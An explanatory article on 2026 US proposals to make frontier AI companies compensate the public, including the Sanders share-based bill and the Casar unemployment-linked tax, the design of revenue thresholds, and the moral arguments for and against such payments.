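# Legal triggers that would oblige frontier AI companies to compensate the public

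## What a compensation trigger is and who has proposed one

A compensation trigger is a legal rule that requires a company to pay the public when a measurable event occurs. The event can be internal to the company, such as its yearly sales passing a set figure, or external, such as a rise in national unemployment. In 2026, politicians, law professors and some AI executives in the United States proposed such rules for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

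Two bills in Congress put the idea into legal text. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825 (the Sanders bill), on 18 June. It would require large AI companies to give half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds assets for a country or state. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044 (the Casar bill), on 6 August. It would tax AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment.

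### The five parts of a trigger

A tax office can collect payments under a compensation trigger only if the rule specifies five things: which companies it covers, what quantity it measures, the level of that quantity at which the duty to pay begins (the threshold), what a covered company owes, and who receives the payment.

Many early proposals left several of their terms open. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (May 2026) describes two of them. Tom Steyer, then running for governor of California, wanted to charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process, but did not name the fraction. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted AI firms to make a "contribution" to a fund for workers, but had not decided whether it would be a tax. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did name a rate. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A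 new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that he suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models, with the money "redistributed in some way."

H.R. 10102, a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, contains a more complete rule. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes it as a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger data centers use. The data center's operator pays the tax, whether or not it is an AI company.

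| Proposal | Covers | Quantity | Threshold | Owed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyer | Large AI companies | Units of data processed | Not stated | A fraction of a cent per unit | A sovereign wealth fund |
| Kelly (as of May) | AI firms | Not stated | Not stated | A contribution of unstated size | A federal fund for workers |
| Amodei | AI companies | Revenue from model use | Not stated | 3% | Not stated |
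| Salinas | Data centers | Electricity used | 1 megawatt of power capacity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure |

The choice of quantity has drawn the sharpest technical criticism. Steyer's unit of data is the token, the small piece of text or other data that AI models process and that companies use to price their services. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that tokens can be multiplied and divided without limit, and that a government unable to identify the base of a tax is "in trouble." The objection is strong against a flat charge per token, because a company could change how it divides text into tokens. It is weaker against a measure based on revenue, which companies already count for their accounts, although a business that sells many products can still dispute which of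 its revenue comes from AI.

### Cliffs and marginal thresholds

Two laws with the same threshold and rate can treat a growing company very differently. Suppose both set a threshold of $1 billion in yearly revenue and a rate of 10%. Under a cliff threshold, a company that passes $1 billion owes 10% of all its revenue. Under a marginal threshold, it owes 10% of only the revenue above $1 billion.

| Yearly revenue | Tax with a cliff | Tax with a marginal threshold |
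|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $1 billion and one dollar | $100 million | 10 cents |
| $1.5 billion | $150 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $200 million | $100 million |

With a cliff, the single dollar of sales that takes the company past $1 billion costs it $100 million.

The tax also leaves a company worse off at revenues well above the threshold. Suppose a company makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue before the tax. At exactly $1 billion in revenue, it earns $200 million. With one more dollar of revenue, the tax takes half of that profit. The company now keeps only 10 cents per dollar, so it does not earn $200 million again until its revenue reaches $2 billion. Anywhere between those two points, it would have done better to stop growing or to split itself in two. A company with a margin of 10% or less would never regain its earlier profit. With the marginal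 threshold, the first company would earn $300 million before tax at $1.5 billion in revenue and pay $50 million, which leaves it with more than it earned at $1 billion.

A cliff does raise more money from every company above the line, $100 million a year more in this example. It may also suit cases where the public wants a say in how a company behaves, since a very small share of the votes gives it almost none. How much the cliff matters depends on how much a company owes once it crosses the line. Under the Salinas bill as Leddy describes it, a data center just over one megawatt and running at full capacity all year would owe about $88,000, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans. The cliff in the Sanders bill is far larger. A company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would owe half its shares, while a company at or below that figure would owe none.

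### Sharing gains and paying for harm

Compensation triggers share out gains, unlike liability, which makes a company pay for damage it has done. For instance, under the model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer would owe damages only after its AI model had caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Victims would have to show their injury, but not a defect in the model.

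A compensation trigger can require a company to pay without a lawsuit, even in a year when its products hurt nobody. The amount depends on the company's size or the state of the economy rather than on anyone's loss. A company could owe money under both a trigger and liability law.

The proposals' motives overlap more than their mechanisms do. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) lists three ways Congress could use its taxing power on AI: spreading the benefits of innovation more fairly, charging for specific harms, and acquiring a public stake in the companies. The Casar bill belongs partly to the second group, because its sponsors want AI companies to pay for lost jobs. But no worker would have to prove that they lost a job because of AI. That makes the money far easier to collect, but it also means that AI companies might pay more because of an ordinary recession, since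 unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

The sums at stake had become very large. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* notes that even a 2% share of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that his fund would hold about $7 trillion in shares, so it must cover far more than the three best-known developers.

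Little of this reached the Treasury. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Governments depend heavily on taxing work. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, payroll tax revenue would shrink. Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economic effects of AI, estimates that tax revenue in developed countries would fall by 15% in the worst case.

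Widespread disruption to the labor market from AI remains a forecast. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence of it as of July. Supporters of triggers see this uncertainty as an argument in their favor. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Casar's office, that the country needs a plan if the industry is right about job losses, and that the tax will raise little if it is wrong. People who disagree about the future of AI could in principle agree on such a rule today. The Casar bill only partly fits her description, because its lowest rates would apply even while unemployment was low.

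Critics doubt that AI needs its own tax. Holtz-Eakin thinks AI will still produce income and consumption, which governments know how to tax. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whose August analysis Leddy summarizes, expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption and perhaps raise too little to help with the national debt. They would instead revise how all capital is taxed.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, answers that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinational companies. Ramzanali cites figures that partly support this claim. Amazon's effective federal rate was 1.4% and Microsoft's was 2.4%, against a statutory rate of 21%. Part of that gap probably reflects timing, because current law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once, which lowers their tax now and raises it later. The broader reform also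 has a political problem. Holtz-Eakin himself told Bloomberg Government that Congress will not pass an increase in capital gains taxes. The alternative to a narrow tax, which economists dislike, may therefore be one that Congress won't pass.

According to Bloomberg Government, nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress by mid-May. By the end of June, the Sanders bill had appeared, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described a range of progressive plans ahead of the midterm elections, from taxes on tokens to a tax on the energy that data centers use. By October, Ramzanali's catalogue listed 34 options, ten aimed at AI companies and their products and the rest at data centers, chips, data, employers who automate, or taxpayers in general.

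Interest extended beyond the left. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that President Trump said in June he would meet AI companies to discuss arrangements in which "pieces could be given to the American public." He told reporters that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics. Among the companies, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic argued for investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

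The findings in the Sanders bill cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. This is fair as a description of their support for the general idea, but misleading if read as support for the bill. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he agreed with some public ownership, but not 50%. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes or ownership schemes before Congress, neither answered.

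A stake that a company offers voluntarily is also not a compensation trigger, because no law requires it and no measured event sets it off. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who devised the share-based tax that they say Sanders put into practice, think this difference is decisive because a private deal could leave the public without voting rights and a later administration could undo it.

### Where the proposals stand

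No country appears to have a compensation trigger for frontier AI companies in force. Several countries charge digital services taxes on large online platforms, and these may apply to some of the same firms, but governments did not design them for AI. Bloomberg Government found little more than statements of intent in Europe. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, had called for a tax on AI but admitted that he was unsure how to design one. Governments that own stakes in AI companies have generally paid for them. The Congressional Research Service cites China's state-backed venture funds and a £500 million British fund launched in 2026 as examples.

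The proposals in Washington are all still bills or drafts. The Sanders bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the day it was introduced, and in August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action and Sanders as the only sponsor. The Casar bill went to two House committees, Education and Workforce and Ways and Means. Neither bill is known to have advanced further. In August, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, circulated a plan to tax the receipts of data center operators and promised a fuller draft for the fall. By late September, Kelly's fund had become proposed legislation, paid for by tech taxes, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Even a voluntary arrangement would probably need legislation, since people familiar with OpenAI's talks with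 the White House told reporters that a government stake would likely require an act of Congress, according to TechSpot.

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would each have to introduce a new bill, which would start again in committee. In June, Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. A new version would go before the Congress elected in November 2026, and it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

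## Whether the public is owed for what AI companies are built on

The Sanders bill opens with ten findings, which are Congress's stated reasons for passing a law. They describe AI as "a public resource" that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence," including books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research and conversations. According to the first finding, the public should share in the wealth that a public resource generates. The findings cite Alaska as a precedent. A state fund there, built from oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

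According to another finding, a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. This fits badly with the idea that the work is a public resource, which anyone could learn from without permission. If companies stole songs and articles, the money should go to their owners.

The findings also do not explain why human knowledge should be treated like oil, a public resource that earns money for its owner, rather than like a public library, which is free to everyone, including businesses. Alaska could charge oil companies because the state owned the oil fields, and a barrel that one company pumps is gone for everyone else. No government owns human knowledge, and a company that trains a model on a physics textbook leaves the textbook as useful as it was.

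Supporters of payment therefore need to explain why using a "public resource" means the public is owed money. They have four separate arguments: that AI companies used people's work without paying, that they profit from research taxpayers funded, that they draw on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, and that much of their wealth comes from position or luck. Job losses would be another ground for payment, but they are an effect of AI rather than something it is built on.

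### Unpaid use of people's work

Bearer-Friend and Polcz present their share-based tax partly as corrective justice, the principle that whoever wrongs someone should repair the harm. AI companies scraped the public's work and data, often without consent, and their models would be worthless without that material.

The most detailed public account of how an AI company acquired books is Judge William Alsup's order in the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In early 2021, about when Anthropic was founded, one of its founders downloaded a collection of 196,640 pirated books. By July 2022 the company had pirated more than seven million copies. In 2024 an executive sent a message or two to major publishers about licenses, then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings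 and scanned them. It valued books like the plaintiffs' because customers wanted Claude, its AI model, to write well.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. He compared the model to a human reader. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but charging them each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable." He also ruled that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

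The parties then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that they had filed claims for 91% of those books when another judge gave final approval in July 2026. That judge rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

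Anthropic paid the settlement because of how it obtained the books. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought one used copy of each would have owed the authors nothing more, so the settlement does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that AI companies owe for their training data. The money went to identifiable owners, and the public as a whole received nothing. The same sum split equally among all US residents would have been about $4.40 each.

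Rights holders dispute the ruling on training. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup misread a recent Supreme Court decision and passed too quickly over the effect on the market for the original works, which it considers the most important part of the fair use test. Alsup's is a trial court ruling, and higher courts could disagree. AI companies would then owe more, possibly much more. But the money would still go to authors and publishers, so a win for copyright owners would do little to support the claim that everyone is owed.

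The argument for paying the public is stronger where copyright is of no practical use. Millions of people wrote forum posts, reviews and answers to strangers' questions. Few of them could prove that a company used their words, and the sum due to each would be too small to be worth claiming. The high claim rate in the Anthropic case depended on a list of titles with known authors, and no such list exists for online comments. A payment to everybody could substitute for millions of tiny payments that nobody could make accurately. It would be only roughly fair, since a person who never posted anything would receive as much as someone who spent years answering programming questions.

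How much the public would be owed is a separate question. At the trillion-dollar valuation that Bearer-Friend and Polcz give for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, half the company would be worth $500 billion, more than 300 times the settlement. They justify a large share by pointing out that the models would be worthless without the data. But the models would also be worthless without electricity or chips, and the suppliers of those get a market price. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without such books, or without any books at all, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and energy. That extra cost is roughly the most that those books' authors could have bargained for. There is no comparable ceiling for all human writing taken together, because nothing could replace it, but there is also no single seller who could bargain over it.

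### Returns on public research

Taxpayers have a more conventional claim to be treated as investors. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, in *The Entrepreneurial State*, traced the technologies that make the iPhone "smart" to government funding: the internet, GPS, the touch screen and the voice assistant Siri. In her account, the public bears the risk of early research while private companies keep the reward. The Long Now Foundation (2014) summarizes a talk in which she asked whether Google should have returned a small percentage of its billions to the US National Science Foundation, which funded its search algorithm. She proposed that governments take shares in the companies they help, keep a "golden share" of the patents and other intellectual property, or make loans that companies repay only if they succeed.

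Critics dispute both her history and her remedy. In IMF F&D's *Economics Agitator* (2020), Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Italy, calls the evidence "shaky." He accepts that military spending had useful side effects, but doubts anyone has proved that deliberate state direction produced them.

Stian Westlake, then head of policy at the British innovation foundation Nesta, agreed with Mazzucato that governments matter to innovation but rejected her plan for sharing the gains. In Nesta's *Some thoughts on The Entrepreneurial State*, he argued that inventing a technology is a small part of making it useful. Apple had to combine the parts, make them reliable and make deals with phone carriers and record labels. Nokia and Motorola had access to the same public research and lost badly. Westlake reported that British businesses spend about £8 on design, software, marketing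 and similar investments for every £1 they spend on research and development.

He also doubted that anyone could work out what a company owed. A drug company with one product based on one publicly funded molecule is an easy case, but Rolls-Royce relies on hundreds of pieces of research, some vital to its profits and some marginal. AI companies look much more like Rolls-Royce. Their methods come from decades of work in universities and companies in several countries. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, so if using someone's research creates a debt, AI companies would owe part of it to Google.

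Mazzucato, in her answer to Westlake, also published by Nesta, stresses how much risk public agencies take as "investor of first resort." That risk is a good reason to attach conditions to future grants. A company that accepts public money on the condition that it give up 2% of its shares has agreed to those terms. It is harder to justify charging a company for using openly published research decades after the government chose to give it away.

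Westlake's examples of governments sharing in the gains are also modest. Israel's Office of the Chief Scientist collects royalties from the companies it supports, but only until they have repaid the grant with interest. Finland's technology agency likewise recovers no more than it lent. Under that model, AI companies would owe the public the cost of the research that helped them, however valuable the companies became.

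### Inherited knowledge

Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, made the classic argument for a debt to society in *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96. He argued that the earth in its natural state belongs to everyone, while farmers own the improvements they make to it. Because those improvements cannot be separated from the soil, farmers end up owning both, and so each landowner owes the community a "ground-rent." Paine proposed to take a tenth of all property when its owner died, and more from estates that passed to distant relatives. The fund would give everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

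Paine's argument about land depends on exclusion. A person who fences a field keeps everyone else out, and Paine described the payments he proposed as compensation for that loss. Training a model on a book does not stop anyone from reading it, so the argument does not apply to AI.

Paine knew he needed a different principle for other kinds of wealth. He wrote that a man alone on an island or a continent can't become rich. Whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce, he argued, comes from living in society, and they owe part of it back. This principle applies to AI companies, but it applies equally to shipping lines, hotels and newspapers.

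Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, tried to estimate the debt. His *UBI and Flat Tax* responded to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's proposal for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Simon compared incomes in the richest and poorest countries and attributed the difference mainly to "social capital," by which he meant stored knowledge, organization and government. He concluded that social capital produces about 90% of income in rich societies. He thought a 90% flat income tax was morally defensible, but suggested that 70% would be enough to fund all US government programs and pay every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30% of their income, three times the 10% he guessed they had really earned.

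Gar Alperovitz, a political economist, and Lew Daly, of the think tank Demos, developed the same idea in their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008). *The Undeserving Rich*, a Dollars & Sense article based on the book, gives their evidence. An American worker today produces perhaps 15 times as much per hour as one in 1870, without working any harder. The economist Robert Solow attributed nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change in a broad sense. William Baumol, another economist, calculated that innovations since 1870 account for nearly 90% of current output. Alperovitz and Daly call this inheritance from past innovation an unearned gift and ask why it should not benefit everyone more equally.

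The figures show how much poorer people would be without accumulated knowledge, but not what share of income society should get. Suppose output equals knowledge multiplied by effort, with knowledge at 10 and effort at 1. Output would fall by 90% if knowledge fell to 1, and by 100% if effort fell to zero. If society and the worker were each owed whatever would be lost without their contribution, they would together be owed 190% of what they produced. When two things are both necessary, arithmetic alone cannot determine how to divide the product between them. For the same reason, the claim that AI models would be worthless without the public's data does not establish what share of their value the public is owed.

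Another objection, raised by the political scientist Bradley Watson in his review of *Unjust Deserts* (2009) for the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, is that if past society made today's profits possible, the claim belongs to past society, whose members are dead. People living now did no more to invent calculus than AI companies did. Watson added that philosophy, religion and art also build on earlier work, and that the proper response is to be grateful and pass something on.

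Simon's essay contains a possible answer, since he saw no moral basis for an unlimited right to inherit. On this reading, living people are equal heirs to an estate rather than collectors of a debt owed to the dead. This argument is more persuasive than one about theft and repayment, but much broader. It would justify taxing everyone who earns more than their effort explains, including surgeons and landlords, and it gives no reason to begin with AI. It also doesn't require the public to hold shares. In *Philippe Van Parijs Replies*, Van Parijs accepted much of Simon's view but denied that it means a basic income can be funded only from dividends.

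### Position and luck

Everyone inherits the same public stock of knowledge, yet only a few companies have made fortunes from AI. Part of the explanation may be what economists call rent, meaning income above what was needed to get someone to supply their land, labor or capital. Alperovitz and Daly trace the idea to early 19th-century England, where grain shortages made landowners rich without any effort. David Ricardo attributed their gains to the fertility and location of their land. John Stuart Mill extended the point to other "wealth created by circumstances," and Henry George applied it to land that became valuable because a city had grown around it.

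Technology can produce similar gains. Several inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time because they start from the same knowledge. Alexander Graham Bell got the credit for the telephone, although Elisha Gray and Antonio Meucci developed versions of it at about the same time or earlier. If someone else would have made a breakthrough within a year, the winner brought it forward by at most a year but may be rewarded for decades. Several AI companies have built comparable models by similar methods. Any one company's success may owe a good deal to early access to money and chips.

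But if rivals are really so close together, competition should force prices down and leave little rent to tax. Large rents require a lasting lead, and the best-known AI developers still lose money.

The other difficulty is that a lucky winner may look overpaid only because the losers are overlooked. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on a race that one of them will win, and the prize is worth $110 billion. The winner comes out $100 billion ahead, but each company entered with only a one-in-ten chance of the prize, worth $11 billion on average. If the public took half of the prize, that average would fall to $5.5 billion and no company would have reason to enter. Land is different because it exists no matter how much its owner earns from it.

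This means that a fair measure has to allow for failed investments as well as successful ones, but it does not defeat the argument. Some AI fortunes may well exceed any reasonable reward for risk, especially if one company comes to control a product that everyone needs. Of the four arguments, this one best explains why some companies should pay more than others, because it depends on what they gained rather than on ingredients available to all.

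### What the public already receives

Even if AI companies owe something for their inputs, they may already be returning much of it to the public through cheap and useful products. When a product is worth more to its buyers than they pay for it, economists call the difference consumer surplus. Westlake cites an estimate that free Google searches were worth $500 a year to each user. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovative businesses keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations.

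Nordhaus published that estimate in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He treated profits above a normal return on capital as the reward for innovation, and compared them with the total gains from rising productivity in US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. In his model, companies at first kept about 7% of the gains from an innovation, and competition then reduced that advantage by about a fifth each year. Over the life of an innovation, they kept 2.2% of the gains. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

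If Simon and Nordhaus were both right, society would contribute 90% of what makes innovation valuable and receive almost 98% of the benefit. The two numbers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, but together they weaken the idea that the public as a whole is left worse off. Westlake notes that even if innovators kept ten times the share Nordhaus estimated, most of the value would still go to others.

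However, the estimate is an average for an entire economy over a period that ended before the largest online platforms had developed. A company with a lasting monopoly would keep a far larger share. Consumer surplus also goes to a product's users, who may not be the people whose work went into it. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator gains little from being able to use it. Even 2% of a very large sum can make wealth much less equal when it is shared among a small number of shareholders, which is Alperovitz and Daly's concern.

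Companies also pay ordinary taxes. Westlake observed that more than 20% of British corporate profits went to the government in corporation tax, which raised over £40 billion a year, compared with a science budget of about £5 billion. He asked those worried about tax avoidance to consider whether companies would find it easier to dodge taxes or to manipulate an untested system of golden shares. Governments have thousands of tax inspectors but very few people with experience as part-owners of companies.

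An LSE article makes the opposite case, that many companies that benefit from state funding move jobs abroad and pay very little tax. Loss-making AI developers do pay very little tax for now, although their employees pay income tax and the companies will owe more if they become profitable. Unless AI companies have an obligation that other companies lack, this is an argument for repairing the corporate tax.

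### Contributors abroad

The findings in the Sanders bill credit humanity with creating AI and conclude that its wealth "must benefit humanity." The spending section provides for payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone in the United States. But people around the world wrote the books, code and conversations that companies used, and about 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States.

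Each person would receive much less if the money were shared with the whole world rather than only with people in America. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that a 5% annual dividend from a $7 trillion fund would pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The same $350 billion a year, divided among all 8.3 billion people in the world, would come to about $42 each.

Earlier writers noticed the problem. Paine wrote that his principle was general and not suited to one country alone, and he promised £100 to a fund in France and the same to one in England. Simon derived the value of social capital from the gap between rich and poor countries. If that gap reflects unequal access to knowledge and not unequal effort, people in poor countries would seem to have the better claim. He set aside the question of justice between nations, remarking only that rich countries could help cheaply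 by exporting knowledge. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What the Steve Jobs Movie Won't Tell You About Apple's Success* notes that the benefits of research funding do not necessarily stay in the country that paid for it.

A defender of national payments could argue that Congress can tax only those within its reach, and that other countries are free to do the same. This argument works for a modest cash tax, because a company can pay 2% of its revenue in each of several countries. It works badly for the Sanders bill, because two governments cannot each hold half of a company without leaving its private owners nothing.

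Another defense is that the United States supplies the courts, power grids, universities and police that AI companies rely on, which would justify payments to Americans in particular. But this replaces a claim based on humanity's books and conversations with one based on public services, which ordinary taxes already fund. The argument about public research raises the least difficulty over which country should be paid, because the government that funded a project is the natural one to receive the return.

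### Why the payment would wait until a company is large

A debt for using someone's work begins when the use begins. Anthropic downloaded its first pirated books in early 2021, two years before it released Claude to the public. Any debt to the authors began then, and a failed start-up that had copied the same books would have owed them just as much. The settlement's payment of $3,000 per book does not depend on how much money Anthropic later made.

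The Sanders bill, by contrast, applies a threshold regardless of how a company got its training data. A company just above the threshold would owe half its shares even if it had licensed every word, while one just below would owe nothing even if it had pirated every book it used. The duty also extends to businesses that may never have trained a model, because the bill counts AI data centers, chips for AI and advanced robotics as AI businesses. A chipmaker uses scientific knowledge, as any manufacturer does, but it has not taken anyone's songs or articles to train on.

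A size threshold therefore needs a separate justification. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the cost would fall mainly on shareholders, who have "the greatest ability to pay." Ability to pay is a standard principle of taxation and does not depend on a claim that data was stolen. However, high receipts do not always mean wealth. A company with $300 million in sales and $1 billion in costs has no profit, although its shareholders may still be rich if investors expect it to do well.

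Another possible reason is that the debt exists from the start and the government waits to collect it. Similarly, Paine thought the community was owed its share all along, but chose to collect it at death because that was the time that "best admits it," when the former owner loses nothing and the heir has not yet come to rely on the money. A loan that a company repays only if it succeeds follows similar logic.

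Delayed collection could even justify a cliff, because a company that passed the threshold would owe all of its old debt at once, including the part for work it used while it was small. Under a marginal threshold, it would not pay for that earlier use. But the amount collected would have to match the debt. Two companies that had used the same books and articles would owe the same sum, even if one were worth ten times as much as the other. Under the Sanders bill, the larger company would hand over shares worth ten times as much. Taking an equal percentage of each company makes more sense if the public is a co-owner than if it is a creditor, and only some of the arguments treat it as a co-owner.

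### What each argument would measure

Each argument points to a different quantity, and none of them leads directly to a company's receipts.

| Ground for payment | What to measure | When payment falls due | Natural recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid use of work | Works used in training, and how the company obtained them | When the company copies them | The people who made or own the works |
| Public research | Sales of products that rely on funded research, perhaps up to the cost of the grant | When those sales begin | The government or agency that paid |
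| Inherited knowledge | Everyone's income or inherited wealth | Every year, or at death | Everyone, in principle worldwide |
| Position and luck | Profit above a normal return, after allowing for losses | When such profit appears | The public of each country where the company earns it |
| Ability to pay | Profit, or the wealth of shareholders | When they can afford it | Whatever Congress chooses to fund |

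A charge for unpaid work would require companies to disclose their training data. The Anthropic case suggests that they could do so if the law didn't require a count of copies. The company admitted that it could not even estimate how many times it had copied each book, because training involves so much copying. But it had a spreadsheet showing which collections it had used to train its various models. It gave the spreadsheet to the authors' lawyers and later took it back. A law could reasonably require a list of works or collections, with their sources.

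For public research, the measurement is practical only when the government has already written a royalty or a right to shares into the grant. Inherited knowledge is not a reason for a trigger specific to AI, since the same reasoning applies to every high income. Simon would have used a general income tax, and Paine a tax on estates.

Rents are the best fit for a trigger aimed at particular companies, but they are hard to measure. Someone has to decide what a normal return is for a risky business, and over how many years losses should count. Mistakes could discourage useful investment or exempt real windfalls.

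Receipts are much easier to count, so it is reasonable to use them as a stand-in, but they don't reflect how a company behaves. Under the Sanders bill, a company could not reduce what it owed by licensing books or paying the people who answer questions online, so the tax would give it no reason to do either.

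## Triggers set by revenue

Lawmakers can use revenue to determine which companies pay, how much they pay, or both. Britain's digital services tax uses it for both. The Sanders bill uses revenue only to determine whether a company owes anything, because the charge is half the company's shares no matter how far its revenue exceeds the threshold.

### How the Sanders bill picks out companies

Under the Sanders bill, a company would find out whether it owes the tax in four steps:

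1. It checks whether it is a corporation or partnership that runs an AI business in any tax year beginning after 31 December 2025.
2. It adds up the gross receipts from its AI businesses for the calendar year in which that tax year begins.
3. It adds the AI receipts of related companies, which broadly means companies under common ownership of more than 50%.
4. It compares the total with $200 million. If the total is higher, it owes the tax.

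The third step stops a group from avoiding the threshold by splitting its revenue among subsidiaries. If one parent owns five AI subsidiaries with receipts of $50 million each, the total is $250 million and all five exceed the threshold. A robot maker with $5 million in sales could owe half its shares because of its sister companies' sales.

The bill takes some details from an existing receipts test in section 448 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code. Companies subtract refunds and include the receipts of any predecessor business. They also scale up receipts from a short year to a full-year figure. Under a rule like the one in section 448, a company that opened at the start of October and took in $60 million by the end of December would count as having $240 million in receipts.

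The bill treats research as a business even if the researchers have nothing to sell yet, but a laboratory still needs receipts to cross the revenue threshold. A laboratory that investors value at $30 billion would therefore owe nothing if it had no sales.

### The four activities

A business is an AI business if it engages in "activities related to" any of four things.

| Activity | What the bill counts | Who could qualify besides model developers |
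|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | Sites used to develop or run AI models "at scale," and other sites above 20 megawatts with very high power per rack or liquid cooling | Cloud companies, data center landlords, some cryptocurrency miners |
| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, and products containing chips, that will be used in AI data centers or to train or run models at scale | Chipmakers, server assemblers, makers of network and storage equipment |
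| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations | Cloud platforms that sell access to other companies' models |
| Advanced robotics | Researching or making machines that use AI to work at least partly without direct human control, for commercial or industrial use | Makers of warehouse robots, self-steering tractors and milking robots |

Only the bill's definition of AI services sets a minimum amount of computing. A milking robot that uses a small vision model to find the cow's udder counts as advanced robotics, even though its maker isn't a frontier AI company. A data center that draws more than 20 megawatts and cools its hardware in liquid also qualifies, even if it only mines Bitcoin.

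The words "related to" could extend the bill further, perhaps to companies that build data centers or supply their pumps. The bill does not define "artificial intelligence" or "at scale" either. The Treasury could settle these questions by regulation, but until it did, many companies would not know whether they were in an AI business.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* concludes that the government would get half of everything "from Amazon to Nvidia to Microsoft to SpaceX," although the bill would limit the stake to their AI businesses. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the estimate is about $1,000 a year, not a month) names Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell. Nvidia and Dell would clearly be covered, since they sell chips and servers to AI data centers. It is less clear whether Tesla's cars would count, because a family car with driver assistance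 is not obviously a machine for commercial or industrial use.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the targets as the "largest" AI companies and complains of "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs," but the $200 million revenue threshold doesn't match that description. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* is right that the bill would probably reach well beyond the leading firms. The tax's title uses the term "systemically important," which does not describe a robotics company with $210 million in sales in any ordinary sense.

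The case for including the big suppliers is stronger. Chipmakers and cloud companies can earn large profits from AI while the developers who buy from them lose money, so a law limited to developers could miss much of the gain. The estimate of a $7 trillion fund also depends on including these suppliers, although a much higher revenue threshold would still cover the companies that account for most of that value.

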